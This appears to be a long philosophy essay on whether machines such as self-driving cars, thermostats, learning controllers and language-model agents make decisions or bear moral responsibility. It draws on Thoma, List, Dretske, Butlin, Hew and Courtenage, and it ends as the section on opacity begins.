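Suppose an engineer set w at 2 a year ago, and the car takes path A. The engineer chose to favour passengers over pedestrians, which is a moral choice by any standard, but knew nothing of this van or this pedestrian. The program supplied the four risk estimates and selected the path. Its estimates matter as much as the weight does. With equal weights, if it had put the pedestrian's risk on path A at 0.007 instead of 0.010, the total for A would have been 0.009 and the car would have taken A without any change to w. On the permissive reading, both the engineer and the program made a moral choice, but on the stricter reading only the engineer did, because the program treats w as just another number, like a penalty for using too much fuel.

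NHTSA's "greater weight" for children can be put in the same form. Accepting the loss of 86 to 280 unbelted passengers to save 39 children means valuing each child's life at least 2.2 times as much as an unbelted passenger's on the low estimate, and 7.2 times as much on the high one. This calculation leaves out the belted passengers whom the agency also hoped to save, and its separate argument that safety devices should not cause deaths. Officials applied the weight once, when they decided what kind of air bag to allow, and no car ever computed it.

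### One case or a hundred thousand

People who set such numbers for a machine need to know whose decision the machine is standing in for. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. Machines that can't bear moral responsibility act on behalf of people, who might be individual users or those who control many machines at once, such as designers and regulators. Thoma argues that these two perspectives can lead to different recommendations even when everyone agrees about the facts and about what matters.

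In one of Thoma's cases, an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The expected number saved is 1 at the first and 1.5 at the second. The standard approach in AI is to maximise the expected value of whatever goals the system has, so the centre would send its team to the second accident. It would do so even if the chance of saving three were only 34%, since 0.34 × 3 = 1.02. Thoma believes that many people would save the one person for certain, and that doing so would be neither irrational nor immoral.

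Now suppose a designer must settle a hundred independent cases like this at once, using the same rule for all of them. At this scale, always choosing the certain rescue looks unreasonable, because it saves 100 people, while always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

Thoma's driving case has the same structure. A self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside while another car comes up from behind in the next lane. Staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing one person, and changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing two. Changing lanes therefore has fewer expected deaths, 0.002 rather than 0.003. A driver might reasonably stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such encounters, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

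The argument for the user's perspective is partly political. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and companies or governments arguably should not impose one attitude on everyone. Some philosophers therefore want owners to be able to adjust a car's ethical settings. Bendel similarly thinks household robots should do what their owners would do. This approach suits a vacuum cleaner because its choices affect insects but hardly any people outside the home.

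The weight a car gives to passenger harm affects strangers. If every owner chose w = 2, every car would take path A, and the total injury risk per encounter would be 0.012 instead of 0.010. People who are pedestrians as often as they are passengers would all be worse off than under equal weights. Thoma discusses such collective problems and points out that users themselves have reason to accept a common setting. The rescue and lane-change cases differ because a cautious user gains nothing when other people's machines take the gamble, so the conflict with the designer remains.

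Adopting the user's perspective would almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. Adopting the designer's perspective avoids this, but the machines would then make some choices that most people, on reflection, would reject in the individual case. It would also give companies and regulators control over decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma doesn't think that calling the machine a proxy for both user and designer solves the problem, because designers have to frame the decision one way or the other before they can program the machine.

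For cars, another reason to favour the designer's perspective, or at least the regulator's, is that the pedestrian on path A is neither the user nor the designer. The car's owner may never think of pedestrians, but a regulator is supposed to act for them too.

The two perspectives can sometimes be combined if they cover different parts of a decision. NHTSA took the regulator's view when it allowed weaker airbags for everyone. From January 1998 it also let people who had to carry someone at high risk in the front seat have an on-off switch fitted at their own expense. A parent could then turn the airbag off to protect their own child, regardless of what was safest for the population as a whole.

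### Choosing a rule and choosing its instances

One could object that designers make any moral choice before the car leaves the factory, because a program does what its code and parameters make it do in the circumstances. This is nearly right for the early airbag. Its rule was so simple, and the relevant differences between crashes so few, that a careful engineer could have listed most of the cases in advance. In 1984, analysts had already identified the children most at risk.

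The usual reply is that designers choose a rule, not each decision it produces. The engineer who sets w = 2 has not chosen path A, because that choice also depends on risk estimates that did not exist until the car met the van. Similarly, chess programs beat their own designers, who could not have picked the winning moves.

This reply shows that the program does some of the selecting, but not that it makes a moral choice. Suppose a will leaves an estate in equal shares to the grandchildren, and there turn out to be seven. The testator never chose the figure of one seventh, and the executor who divides the money makes no moral choice in arriving at it. If the will instead leaves the house to whichever grandchild needs it most, the executor must judge what counts as need. A planner with fixed weights resembles the first executor, while a language-model agent told to cut costs "without harming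 anyone's work" is more like the second.

Being unable to foresee individual instances also doesn't reduce the designer's part in the moral choice very much. In Thoma's lane-change case, the designer can't know where any of the 100,000 encounters will happen or who will be involved, but can predict that one rule will lead to about 100 more deaths than the other, and the total number of deaths is a large part of what the designer chooses.

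Designers can make a moral choice without noticing it. If the leaked account of the Tempe crash is right, the people who tuned Uber's software were trying to stop the car from reacting to plastic bags. Raising the threshold for reacting to objects makes the ride smoother for the passenger but increases the chance that the car will ignore a person. This trade-off is easy to miss because the threshold looks like a technical setting, unlike an explicit weight on passengers and pedestrians.

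## Degrees of freedom: does more room to act make a decision?

When Uber's test car approached Elaine Herzberg, the two options that mattered were braking and carrying on. Yet one explanation for why we say that cars make decisions and thermostats don't is that a car can do many more things. That explanation conflates several kinds of freedom.

In mechanical engineering, a machine's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. A hinged door has one, and a welding arm with seven joints has seven. The number of possible controller outputs is usually far larger, because it also depends on how finely the controller can set each joint. Discretion depends instead on the instructions, so the same arm has more discretion if its operator asks for a sound weld than if the operator prescribes every movement.

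### Seventy bits and one bit

The argument for counting outputs is short:

1. A decision needs alternatives.
2. A controller with more outputs has more alternatives.
3. Therefore, a controller with more outputs decides more.

A decision plausibly needs at least two alternatives, but adding more doesn't make it more of a decision, just as a race with forty runners isn't more of a race than one with two. The claim that more outputs mean more alternatives is also mistaken, because it confuses what a machine can do in general with what is open to it on a given occasion.

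Suppose the controller sets each of the welding arm's seven joints with a ten-bit number. Each joint then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 positions, and the whole arm has 2⁷⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²¹, postures. The arm welds car doors by replaying a fixed path, which specifies one posture at each moment and stays the same even if a door is missing. The controller's 70 bits of output therefore involve no choice.

Suppose a gun guards a fence, and its controller has one bit of output, fire or hold. The gun fires when its radar detects something the size of a person. The arm has about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many outputs, but the gun's single bit determines whether someone lives. The gun's controller also selects between its outputs, since what it does depends on what comes near the fence.

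This is a problem for counting outputs, but it doesn't show that the gun decides anything in a demanding sense. Its rule has the same form as the rule in Hew's mousetrap, and the people who installed the gun had already decided that it would shoot anything of that size.

A better test keeps the outputs the same and changes the instruction. Suppose the gun's owners replace the rule about size with an order to fire only at people who pose a threat. The controller still has one bit of output, but it now has to decide whether a man running towards the fence is carrying a rifle or a rake. Because the order doesn't define a threat, the controller also has to decide whether a terrified teenager with a real rifle counts as one.

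The same contrast would appear in a gentler setting, such as a care home that uses software to approve or refuse staff requests for leave. If the manager tells the software to refuse any request that would leave fewer than six people on a shift, it only has to count. If the manager instead tells it to keep the home safely staffed and be fair, it can still only approve or refuse each request, but it has to weigh one nurse's family funeral against another's holiday.

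### Measuring what an instruction leaves open

One could also try to measure discretion in bits by counting only the outputs that satisfy the instruction. If M outputs do, the instruction leaves log₂ M bits open. For the scripted arm, M = 1, which leaves zero bits. Now suppose the operator only tells the arm to hold its torch at a certain point and angle. Fixing an object's position and angle takes six numbers, and the arm has seven joints, so it can keep the torch still while its elbow swings through a range of positions. That leaves roughly one joint's worth of freedom, or about ten bits.

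But this count can also mislead, because the moral importance of discretion depends on how much the open options differ, and a large number of them may differ very little. In an empty workshop, it hardly matters which of those thousand or so postures the arm adopts, though some of them might break a technician's ribs if she is standing beside it. The care-home software has only two options, but its choice matters to somebody almost every time.

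*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "underspecification" for something close to discretion, namely the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that operators or designers give it without a concrete specification of how. The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user has to type the queries, choose and read the papers, and write the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and finds the papers itself. The user no longer has to say which papers are relevant, and may not be able to.

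Under this definition, discretion requires both an instruction with gaps in it and a controller that can fill them. A landlord could tell a plain thermostat to keep a frail tenant well, which leaves almost everything open, but the thermostat can't pursue that goal until somebody works out a temperature for it.

Underspecification is one of four characteristics that Chan and colleagues associate with increasing agency. The others are goal-directedness, long-term planning and directness of impact, the degree to which a system affects the world without a human in between. The gun with the radar rule has a very direct impact but almost no underspecification, so it is a poor candidate for a decision-maker even though it is very dangerous.

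Chan and colleagues also say that many factory robots lack agency, even though they run for long periods without an operator. Their reason is that these robots stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. The welding arm lacks agency because its script leaves it nothing to decide. Its confinement to the factory doesn't seem to be the reason, since a robot that sorts scrap might never leave its factory either, but would have a lot to decide if its instructions were to save whatever was worth saving.

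### Whose instructions?

A controller's discretion depends on whose instructions we consider. A passenger who tells a driverless taxi to go to the station leaves the route and hundreds of small manoeuvres open. But since the planner's inputs typically determine its output, a critic could say that it has no more room to act than the welding arm, and that the passenger just doesn't know how the planner is programmed.

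Adding randomness would not answer this critic. Language models usually pick each word at random, favoring the more probable ones, so the same prompt can lead an agent to issue different commands on different runs. But if chance were enough to create the right kind of alternatives, adding a random number generator to a thermostat would make it a decision-maker.

Philosophers have long faced the same problem about people. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. If free will requires the ability to do otherwise, and determinism takes that ability away, nobody in a deterministic world has free will. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) accepts that free will requires alternatives but denies that determinism removes them.

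List requires the other action to be possible outright, and he rejects two easier replies. Some philosophers say a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so if she had tried. But this would be true of someone whose obsession makes her unable to try. Others say she only needs a general disposition to do otherwise when she tries. But a pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly and freezes at an audition has that disposition and still can't play the sonata there.

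The argument relies on two levels of description. A person's psychological state can't change unless something physical changes too, but many different physical states can underlie the same psychological state. The idea transfers easily to a taxi. Let s₁ and s₂ be two exact states of its computer's memory, which differ only in whether the estimated distance to a cyclist is 20.04 or 19.96 metres. Let σ be the mapping from these exact states to a description of what the planner "believes" and "wants". In both states it "believes" that a cyclist is about 20 metres ahead and "wants" to reach the station without hitting anyone. Call that description A:

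σ(s₁) = σ(s₂) = A

The program is deterministic, so each memory state leads to one action:

s₁ → steer round the cyclist

s₂ → brake

Each memory state leads to only one action. But A is compatible with both actions, so at the level of beliefs and goals the planner could do either. In List's terms, both actions are "agentially" possible, although only one is physically possible.

List thinks we normally have the higher level in mind. When people ask whether Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not the whole physical history of the world. List draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always implies an "in view of" clause, which speakers often leave out. This also clears up the dispute about the taxi, which could have taken another street in view of the passenger's instruction, but not in view of its code and sensor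 readings.

List argues that an agent can fully endorse one of several possible actions, so the action that occurs need not be a fluke just because another was possible. Martin Luther, who reportedly said that he could do no other, could have renounced his criticism of the Church, but only by betraying his convictions.

### List's case for free will in machines

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) applies this account to AI. On List's definition, something has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities and has causal control over its actions. Causal control means that it would not have acted as it did without its goals and beliefs, and that with them it would do the same in similar circumstances. To find out whether a system qualifies, List asks whether we explain its behaviour better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. A good explanation of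 this kind is evidence of free will, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

Thermostats and chess computers don't qualify. We can describe a chess program as considering its moves and choosing the best one, but we can explain its play just as well without choice, as a function that maps each board position to a unique next position. We often have no workable explanation of what people do that leaves out their choices. List argues that the same could be true of an AI system so complex that other kinds of explanation are practically infeasible.

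Many AI systems act only when someone prompts them, but they may still be agents. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the time. List also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance.

List sets out criteria but does not claim that current systems meet them. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents built on language models and found that generative AI satisfies all three conditions.

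In the *Synthese* version of the paper, List adds that free will may come in degrees, partly because the scope for choice can be wider or narrower. This gives little support to measuring that scope by counting outputs, because the alternatives List has in mind are courses of action that help explain what an agent does, and hardly any of the welding arm's postures would appear in such an explanation.

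The taxi's planner is a difficult case for List, who concedes that determinism at the psychological level would undermine free will. In the cyclist example, the future branched only because the description rounded both distances to 20 metres. If we state the planner's "beliefs" to two decimal places, each one leads to a single action. Psychologists have no comparably precise description of people that predicts what they will do, but the planner's engineers may well have one for the planner, in which case it belongs with the chess computer.

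### Are these real alternatives?

Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, object that the branching at the higher level reflects only the physical details that level leaves out. A person's psychological state could have had a different physical basis, which would have led to a different action, but it didn't. If we hold the actual past and the laws of nature fixed, only one future is possible, and this applies to psychology too because psychological facts depend on physical ones. List could decline to hold all of that fixed, but other philosophers already defend free will this way, and Cyr and Gilley think List gives no reason to find that defense any easier to accept.

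*No Easy Compatibilism* also has an analogy that applies directly to programs. A video game seems to offer the player two ways forward, but each would require different code, and the code actually running leads to only one of them. A player who discovered this would be right to think there was no genuine alternative. Likewise, an engineer who reads 19.96 in the taxi's memory knows that the taxi will brake.

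Birch (2020) argues in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument* that List's definition of agential possibility assumes what it is supposed to prove, because it lets only the psychological past limit what an agent can do. Birch adds the principle that an action is open to an agent only if it is also physically possible. Under determinism, the initial state of the universe, the laws of physics and the mapping σ together entail everything the agent does. An agent who has no alternative to any of these has no alternative to the action. Birch allows that a defender of List could reject the added principle. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, also argues that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise, using a probabilistic model based on assumptions List is committed to.

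In *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, Menges (2021) thinks that "could have done otherwise" has more than one everyday sense. Suppose Afia wants a drink of water and gets up, and we later learn which physical state underlay her desire and that this state could only have led to her getting up. It then seems natural to say that she could not have stayed in her chair, even though she could have in List's sense. Menges suggests that moral reasoning should guide the choice between levels of description.

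These objections seriously weaken List's claim that there are outright alternatives in a deterministic world. They are less useful for separating machines from people, because they also apply to people if human brains are deterministic. Anyone who still wants to say that people make decisions needs a weaker sense of "alternative", such as an option that a system represents, compares with others and would take if it came out best. List would probably call this sense watered down, but it still distinguishes a planner, which has such alternatives, from a scripted arm, which has none regardless of how many joints it has.

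A more demanding view is that free will also requires discretion over goals. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* treats List's conditions as necessary but insufficient, and reserves "strong free will" for beings that can revise their ultimate goals in the light of their values. It holds that this requires consciousness and the kind of emotions involved in blaming and thanking people, and that current AI systems lack these. This is a much larger claim than the one about goals, and harder to test. The care home's software decides what is fair to the two nurses, but the manager gave it the goals of fairness and safe staffing. A human deputy with the same instructions would have no more discretion over the rota, but could conclude that the home was badly run and resign.

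## Learned and hand-coded policies

An engineer might have given the care home's software its standard of fairness by writing a rule that puts funerals before holidays. Or training might have set the software's parameters from ten years of managers' verdicts on leave requests, without anyone writing a rule about funerals. One could argue that only the trained version decides, because the engineer already made the decision for the hand-coded one. The American philosopher Fred Dretske developed a theory that supports this view.

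### Dretske's bird

Dretske held that an action is behaviour that thought controls. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer, 2007) quotes his short version: "The thinking must explain the doing." But nerves and muscles already seem to explain every movement, which leaves nothing for thought to explain.

Dretske's solution depends on a distinction between triggering causes and structuring causes. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates it with a friend's garage door that opens on a warm day. The triggering cause is the heat, which bent a metal strip in a thermostat and closed a circuit. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in hot weather, or wired it that way as a joke. Dretske thought that reasons explain behaviour as structuring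 causes. Nerves explain how a bird's peck came about, and what the bird has learned explains why a particular sight leads to pecking at all.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory as three conditions. An output of type B is an action only if:

1. The system has internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state.
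3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

For example, a bird might learn to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, which meets the first condition. While exploring, the bird pecks at a red pellet and likes the taste. After it eats a few more, the visual state starts to cause pecking, which meets the second. It also meets the third, because pecking in that state would not have been rewarded if the state had nothing to do with red pellets. Dretske would say that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird in some sense believes they are there.

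A thermostat meets the first condition, since the bend in its metal strip correlates with the temperature. It even has something like the third, since an engineer connected the strip to the furnace because of that correlation. But the thermostat didn't learn anything, and the engineer's beliefs and goals explain its wiring.

The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer, fails for a similar reason. Something inside it must track the season and trigger the change. Dretske objected to botanists' saying that it changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators, because it would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. By contrast, a bird that is still learning would give up red pellets if they started to taste foul.

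### Why not evolution or design?

According to Butlin, Dennett (1991) objected in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* that this theory doesn't make clear why learning, rather than evolution or design, must connect the internal state to the behaviour. Natural selection presumably kept the gilia's change of colour because it helped earlier plants to reproduce, and the engineer kept the thermostat's wiring because it worked. In both cases, as with the bird, a useful correlation explains why the connection exists.

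One could reply that without a learning requirement, plants and thermostats would count as agents. Butlin finds this unsatisfying, and it assumes what is in dispute. A better reply is that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew. The bird can learn to eat a food that no ancestor ever met, whereas a thermostat's wiring contains only what the engineer put there. However, by this standard, systems that can still learn have a stronger claim to agency than systems that learned once and then stopped.

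In 1993 Dretske went further and claimed that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) raises the subtler objection that a maker could install an internal state that became a representation only later, once the machine had used it to deal with its surroundings. The maker could even predict what it would come to represent. If this is right, a machine could have most of its behaviour built in at the factory and still meet the spirit of Dretske's theory.

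Dretske's theory also fits simple creatures better than complicated ones. Ludwig (1993) points out in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that a belief rarely leads to only one kind of movement. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may do nothing, insult you back or plot your downfall, depending on what else he believes and wants. Lockery and Stich likewise conclude that the theory works quite well for conditioned animals but poorly for human thought. A motion planner is more like the insulted man in that it can respond to the same cyclist in several ways.

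### A classifier and a game player

Butlin accepts the learning requirement but thinks that Dretske's conditions admit too many systems. His main example is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the right answer. For each training image, AlexNet assigns a probability to every category, and an algorithm then adjusts its parameters to make the correct label more likely next time. Eventually, some internal pattern correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", and training has preserved that causal link because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it is hard to see what goal it pursues. Butlin compares it to a heart, which has a function but is not an agent.

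His contrasting example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. Its input was the pixels on the screen and its only reward was the game score, with no label for the correct move. Its moves also affected what appeared on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A move that scored nothing could therefore still be worth making because it led to a position where points were available.

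On Butlin's account, something is an agent if it selects outputs as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. An output has instrumental value when it helps to bring about later success. DQN learned this value from the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the program's current estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. R is the reward it has just received. Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the state it has reached, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for a little less. The error is the difference between the original estimate, Q(s, a), and a new one made by adding R to the discounted value of Q(s′, a′).

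A heating controller with invented numbers shows how this works. At 5 a.m. the house is cold, and the controller can heat or wait. The controller loses 1 point for the fuel it uses to heat. If the house is warm at 6 a.m., when the tenant gets up, the controller earns 4 points by keeping it warm. If it waits, it earns nothing at either time. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each estimate moves by half the error.

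On the first morning, the controller happens to heat at five. The error is −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1, so its estimate for heating falls to −0.5. At six it receives 4 points, and its estimate for keeping a warm house warm rises to 2. At this stage, waiting at five still looks better than heating. But the controller occasionally tries an action that it rates lower, and the next time it heats at five the error is:

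−1 + 0.9 × 2 − (−0.5) = 1.3

The estimate for heating rises by 0.65 to 0.15, which is now higher than the estimate for waiting. With more mornings, the heating estimate approaches 2.6, even though heating at five loses a point every time, because credit for the warm house at six is passed back to the action that made it possible.

Butlin's test excludes several systems that seem to qualify. A robot that follows an efficient, hand-coded route through a maze takes each turn for the sake of later ones, but it fails because it didn't learn to do so. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best fails because its choices never change the situation it faces next. A planner that uses a model supplied by its programmers also fails, even if it looks many steps ahead. This last exclusion is harder to accept, because the motion planner in an automated car rejects a trajectory based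 on where the car would be in three seconds, which looks like sensitivity to later effects wherever its model came from.

### Language models trained in several ways

In 2022, Butlin concluded that basic language models, which have only learned to predict the next word of existing texts, aren't agents. During training, they receive the right answer after each guess, as AlexNet did, and the guess doesn't affect which text they see next. When someone uses such a model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but the model hasn't learned to take advantage of this.

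But developers usually add further training. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) notes that agentic AI often builds on reinforcement learning, and describes how chatbots learn from users who press "like" or "unlike" buttons. When a model gets a score after writing a whole reply, its situation resembles the slot machines in one way, because the next user's question doesn't depend on the reply. But within the reply, each word changes the input for the next one, and the score depends on all of them. Training can therefore favour an opening sentence because it leads to a better ending.

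Training on long tasks would satisfy Butlin's condition more fully. If an agent gets a reward only when the company's cloud bill has fallen and every service still works, it can learn to list the backups before it deletes anything. But it might also list them first because careful engineers do so in the texts it learned from. Butlin would call listing the backups an action in the first case and only mimicry of an action in the second. In a real agent, both kinds of training probably contribute to the same command, and the record of what the agent did would look the same whichever kind produced it.

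Recent papers disagree about what, if anything, these agents lack. *Position* (2025) argues that language-model agents struggle to meet any standard criterion of agency, and attributes this to the language models at their core. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) views such agents much more favorably. It describes agents in a simulated town called Smallville that choose how to behave by observing, reflecting and planning, a process it considers familiar from everyday psychology. Its argument relies on how the agents work now and gives little weight to how the model inside them was trained.

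*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that agency in engineered systems may require learning through interaction with the physical world, as well as training on fixed data. It also credits bacteria and the Venus flytrap with agency, because persistent internal states and biological objectives organise their behaviour. Dretske would have denied agency to the flytrap, as he did to the scarlet gilia. The emphasis on the physical world also seems too strong if agency depends on learning from consequences. A software agent that deletes a company's backups changes what it will later find on the company's systems, so it can encounter the effects of its actions without physical contact.

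### The same lines twice

If having learned is what makes a controller's output a decision, it should make a difference even when nothing else does. Suppose the heating controller finishes learning, and its maker freezes the policy and prints it out:

at 5 a.m., if the house is cold, heat

at 6 a.m., if the house is warm, keep it warm

An engineer at another firm, who knows when the tenant gets up, writes the same two lines by hand, character for character. In identical flats, the two programs would do the same thing every morning, and they would waste the same amount of fuel if the tenant moved to a job with a later start.

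On Butlin's view, only the trained program performs an action when it turns on the heating. Butlin holds that a system remains an agent after it stops learning, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process, but that a program trained by supervised learning to copy an agent's every move would not be an agent. Kenton and colleagues would call neither the frozen trained program nor the hand-coded one an agent. Bennett would probably also treat the two alike, because one simple mechanism explains everything that either does.

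The best argument for distinguishing learned from hand-coded policies is that they have different explanations. The trained program heats at five because doing so led to good results on earlier mornings, while the hand-coded one does so because an engineer thought it would lead to good results. These are different structuring causes, and explaining why the rule exists requires knowing which one applies.

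But when we say that a controller decided, we are usually describing what happened at the time. At five o'clock on a given morning, both controllers run the same lines on the same reading and produce the same output, so it is odd to say that a decision occurred in one flat and not the other. Ludwig argues similarly that if you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain that person's actions by citing reasons. Philosophers also discuss the "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that emerges by chance from a swamp. Butlin accepts that the swampman would not be an agent at first. His position is consistent, but this implication is a serious weakness in a theory of agency.

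Ordinary software raises the same problem as the swamp case. The maker of the trained controller would copy its policy onto perhaps 100,000 thermostats, none of which has learned anything itself. If the policy's history comes with the file, it presumably also comes with the policy when an engineer reads the printout and retypes the two lines. That engineer's program would then count as acting, while the same program written by an engineer who thought of the two lines independently would not, even though the programs differ only in where the engineers got the idea.

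A controller that is still learning can adapt to a change in the tenant's routine. If the tenant starts getting up at eight and the reward at six disappears, then after five mornings the learner from the earlier example, starting from its final estimates, will rate heating at five lower than waiting. The hand-coded program will keep heating an empty kitchen indefinitely. This is a real difference in what the two machines can do, but they are no longer duplicates, since only the learner contains a rule for changing its rules.

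### Who supplied the rules?

Even if learning doesn't determine whether a machine decides, it might determine whether the machine can deserve blame. Hew argues in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* that machines can't deserve blame. Hew traces a machine's rules back to their source by asking what supplied them, then what supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. If every line of suppliers reaches people outside the machine after a finite number of steps, the machine is not a moral agent and those people hold all the responsibility.

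Tracing the rules back to a human takes one step for a mousetrap and two for the learning thermostat, whose policy came from a learning program that engineers wrote. That program stays the same however much the policy changes. Hew applies the same reasoning to programs that modify their own code and programs that breed and select candidate solutions, because the part that does the modifying or selecting stays fixed. Neural networks might escape the criterion if their units came to supply rules for one another, but not if people set the network's states and weights by training it. To escape the criterion, a machine would have to rewrite the mechanism that supplies its rules until nobody could attribute the result to a human.

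Hew considers the objection that a person's responsibility might dwindle if they build a machine that builds another, and so on for thousands of generations. He replies by imagining that the last machine is a mousetrap. Putting a thousand simple machines between people and a mousetrap doesn't change the trap, so the people remain fully responsible for it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks makers can shed responsibility by adding steps.

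Hew's argument is less convincing as an account of where learned rules come from. Nothing in the temporal-difference formula specifies five o'clock, and it would have produced a different policy for a tenant who works nights. The engineers supplied the learning method, but the resulting policy also depended partly on what happened in the flat in the mornings. Hew could answer that the engineers chose to let the policy depend on this. That is a reason to hold the engineers responsible, but it doesn't show that the rules came entirely from people.

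People must also be able to meet the criterion. Hew counts an adult in her right mind among the suppliers of her own rules, so they don't come entirely from other people. But the basic mechanisms by which human brains learn may be as fixed as the formula in the thermostat, and nobody chooses them. If a person helps to supply her own rules by revising them from experience, we need a further reason to say that a learning machine doesn't. One reason might be that the person understands what her rules are for and the machine doesn't, but Hew's criterion doesn't include understanding.

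### Designed machines and manipulated people

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing machines with people who have been secretly manipulated. In this account, someone is responsible only if they control an action, intend it and know what harm will follow. Intelligent machines can appear to meet all three requirements, as companies can, but Courtenage argues that design undermines the machines' control.

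People can be responsible for what they do even when someone else has restricted their options. Suppose X secretly ensures that Y can only do things that harm Z. Y can still be responsible for ruining Z's reputation if that is what Y really wants. But if X implants the beliefs and desires from which Y chooses, so that Y cannot even conceive of sparing Z, Y is not responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane called this covert nonconstraining control, because the victims do exactly what they want but someone else has determined what they want. Courtenage thinks a machine is always under this kind of control, since its designers set its goals and its way of choosing among options. A machine that rewrites its own design remains under this control, because it evaluates the changes by standards that came from the original design.

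The comparison between a designed machine and a manipulated person is weaker than it looks, because manipulation overrides desires the person already had, and a machine has no earlier will for its design to override. The machine is in some ways closer to a child, who also starts with dispositions that came from nature and other people, and whom we expect to become responsible one day. But a child later acquires other influences and learns to question the first ones, and most machines do nothing comparable.

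Courtenage leaves room for this kind of independence. People design companies too, but companies remain responsible because their human members have wills that the design doesn't determine. Manipulation therefore excuses an agent only if it is total. Courtenage also imagines a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself and to learn from happy people how to do so. A design this weak might leave the robot free enough to be responsible. If so, the excuse fails below some threshold of designer influence, but Courtenage doesn't say where that threshold lies or how anyone could measure it.

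A hand-written instruction can specify a result as loosely as training can, so the line between hand-coded and learned policies is the wrong place for that threshold. The heating controller learned its policy, but its designers chose the reward so narrowly that almost any competent learner would have ended up with the same two lines. The robot is different because its goal is vague and it takes its examples from many people its designers never met. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people resembles the robot in that respect, although its developers then train it further towards the behaviour they want. Any freedom the model has after that comes from how loosely they specified the result.

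### What the makers knew

Learning does make a clear difference to what a machine's makers are likely to know. Suppose a heating system has a valve for each room but only one thermometer, in the hall. Its makers reward it for keeping the thermometer at 20°C and penalise it for using fuel. It learns to open only the hall valve, and a frail tenant spends January in a freezing bedroom. In the flat next door, a landlord's engineer has written the same policy by hand to save money, and the neighbour's bedroom is just as cold.

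The two programs are the same, and neither contains anything about a bedroom or the person in it. If we call one of them a decision to leave someone in the cold, we have to say the same about the other. But the engineer who hand-coded one of them knew which rooms would be cold and accepted it, while the makers of the trained system may never have thought about the bedroom. Their fault is more likely to be that they chose the reward carelessly or failed to test what the system had learned. They might have foreseen the general problem, since a thermometer in the hall plainly doesn't measure the temperature anywhere else.

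A learned policy isn't always harder to predict than a hand-coded one. Anyone who knew the tenant's routine could have predicted that the earlier controller would learn to heat the house at five, but the hand-coded line that reversed a thermostat's switching rule after ten minutes could surprise its programmer as soon as someone fitted underfloor heating. Some philosophers, most notably Andreas Matthias, have argued that learning machines leave nobody who can fairly be blamed for what they do. If so, the reason is that nobody could foresee the machine's behavior, which can also be true of hand-coded programs.

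Makers can also recover some of that foresight by reading a learned policy before they sell the system. If the people who trained the heating system print out its policy, they will find a line that keeps the bedroom valve shut. They then know what the landlord's engineer knew, and if they sell the system anyway, they too have accepted the cold bedroom. This is easy with a two-line policy, but a policy with billions of parameters has no line about the bedroom to find.

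## Opacity: do we say "decided" because we cannot see the mechanism?

If nobody can find out why a heating system leaves a bedroom cold, people may say that the system "decided" to. Opacity would then explain why they use the word, but wouldn't show that the word is right. A much stronger claim is that opacity makes it right. On that view, a machine whose workings nobody can follow does decide things, and would stop deciding them if somebody understood how it worked.

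### Predicting a chess computer

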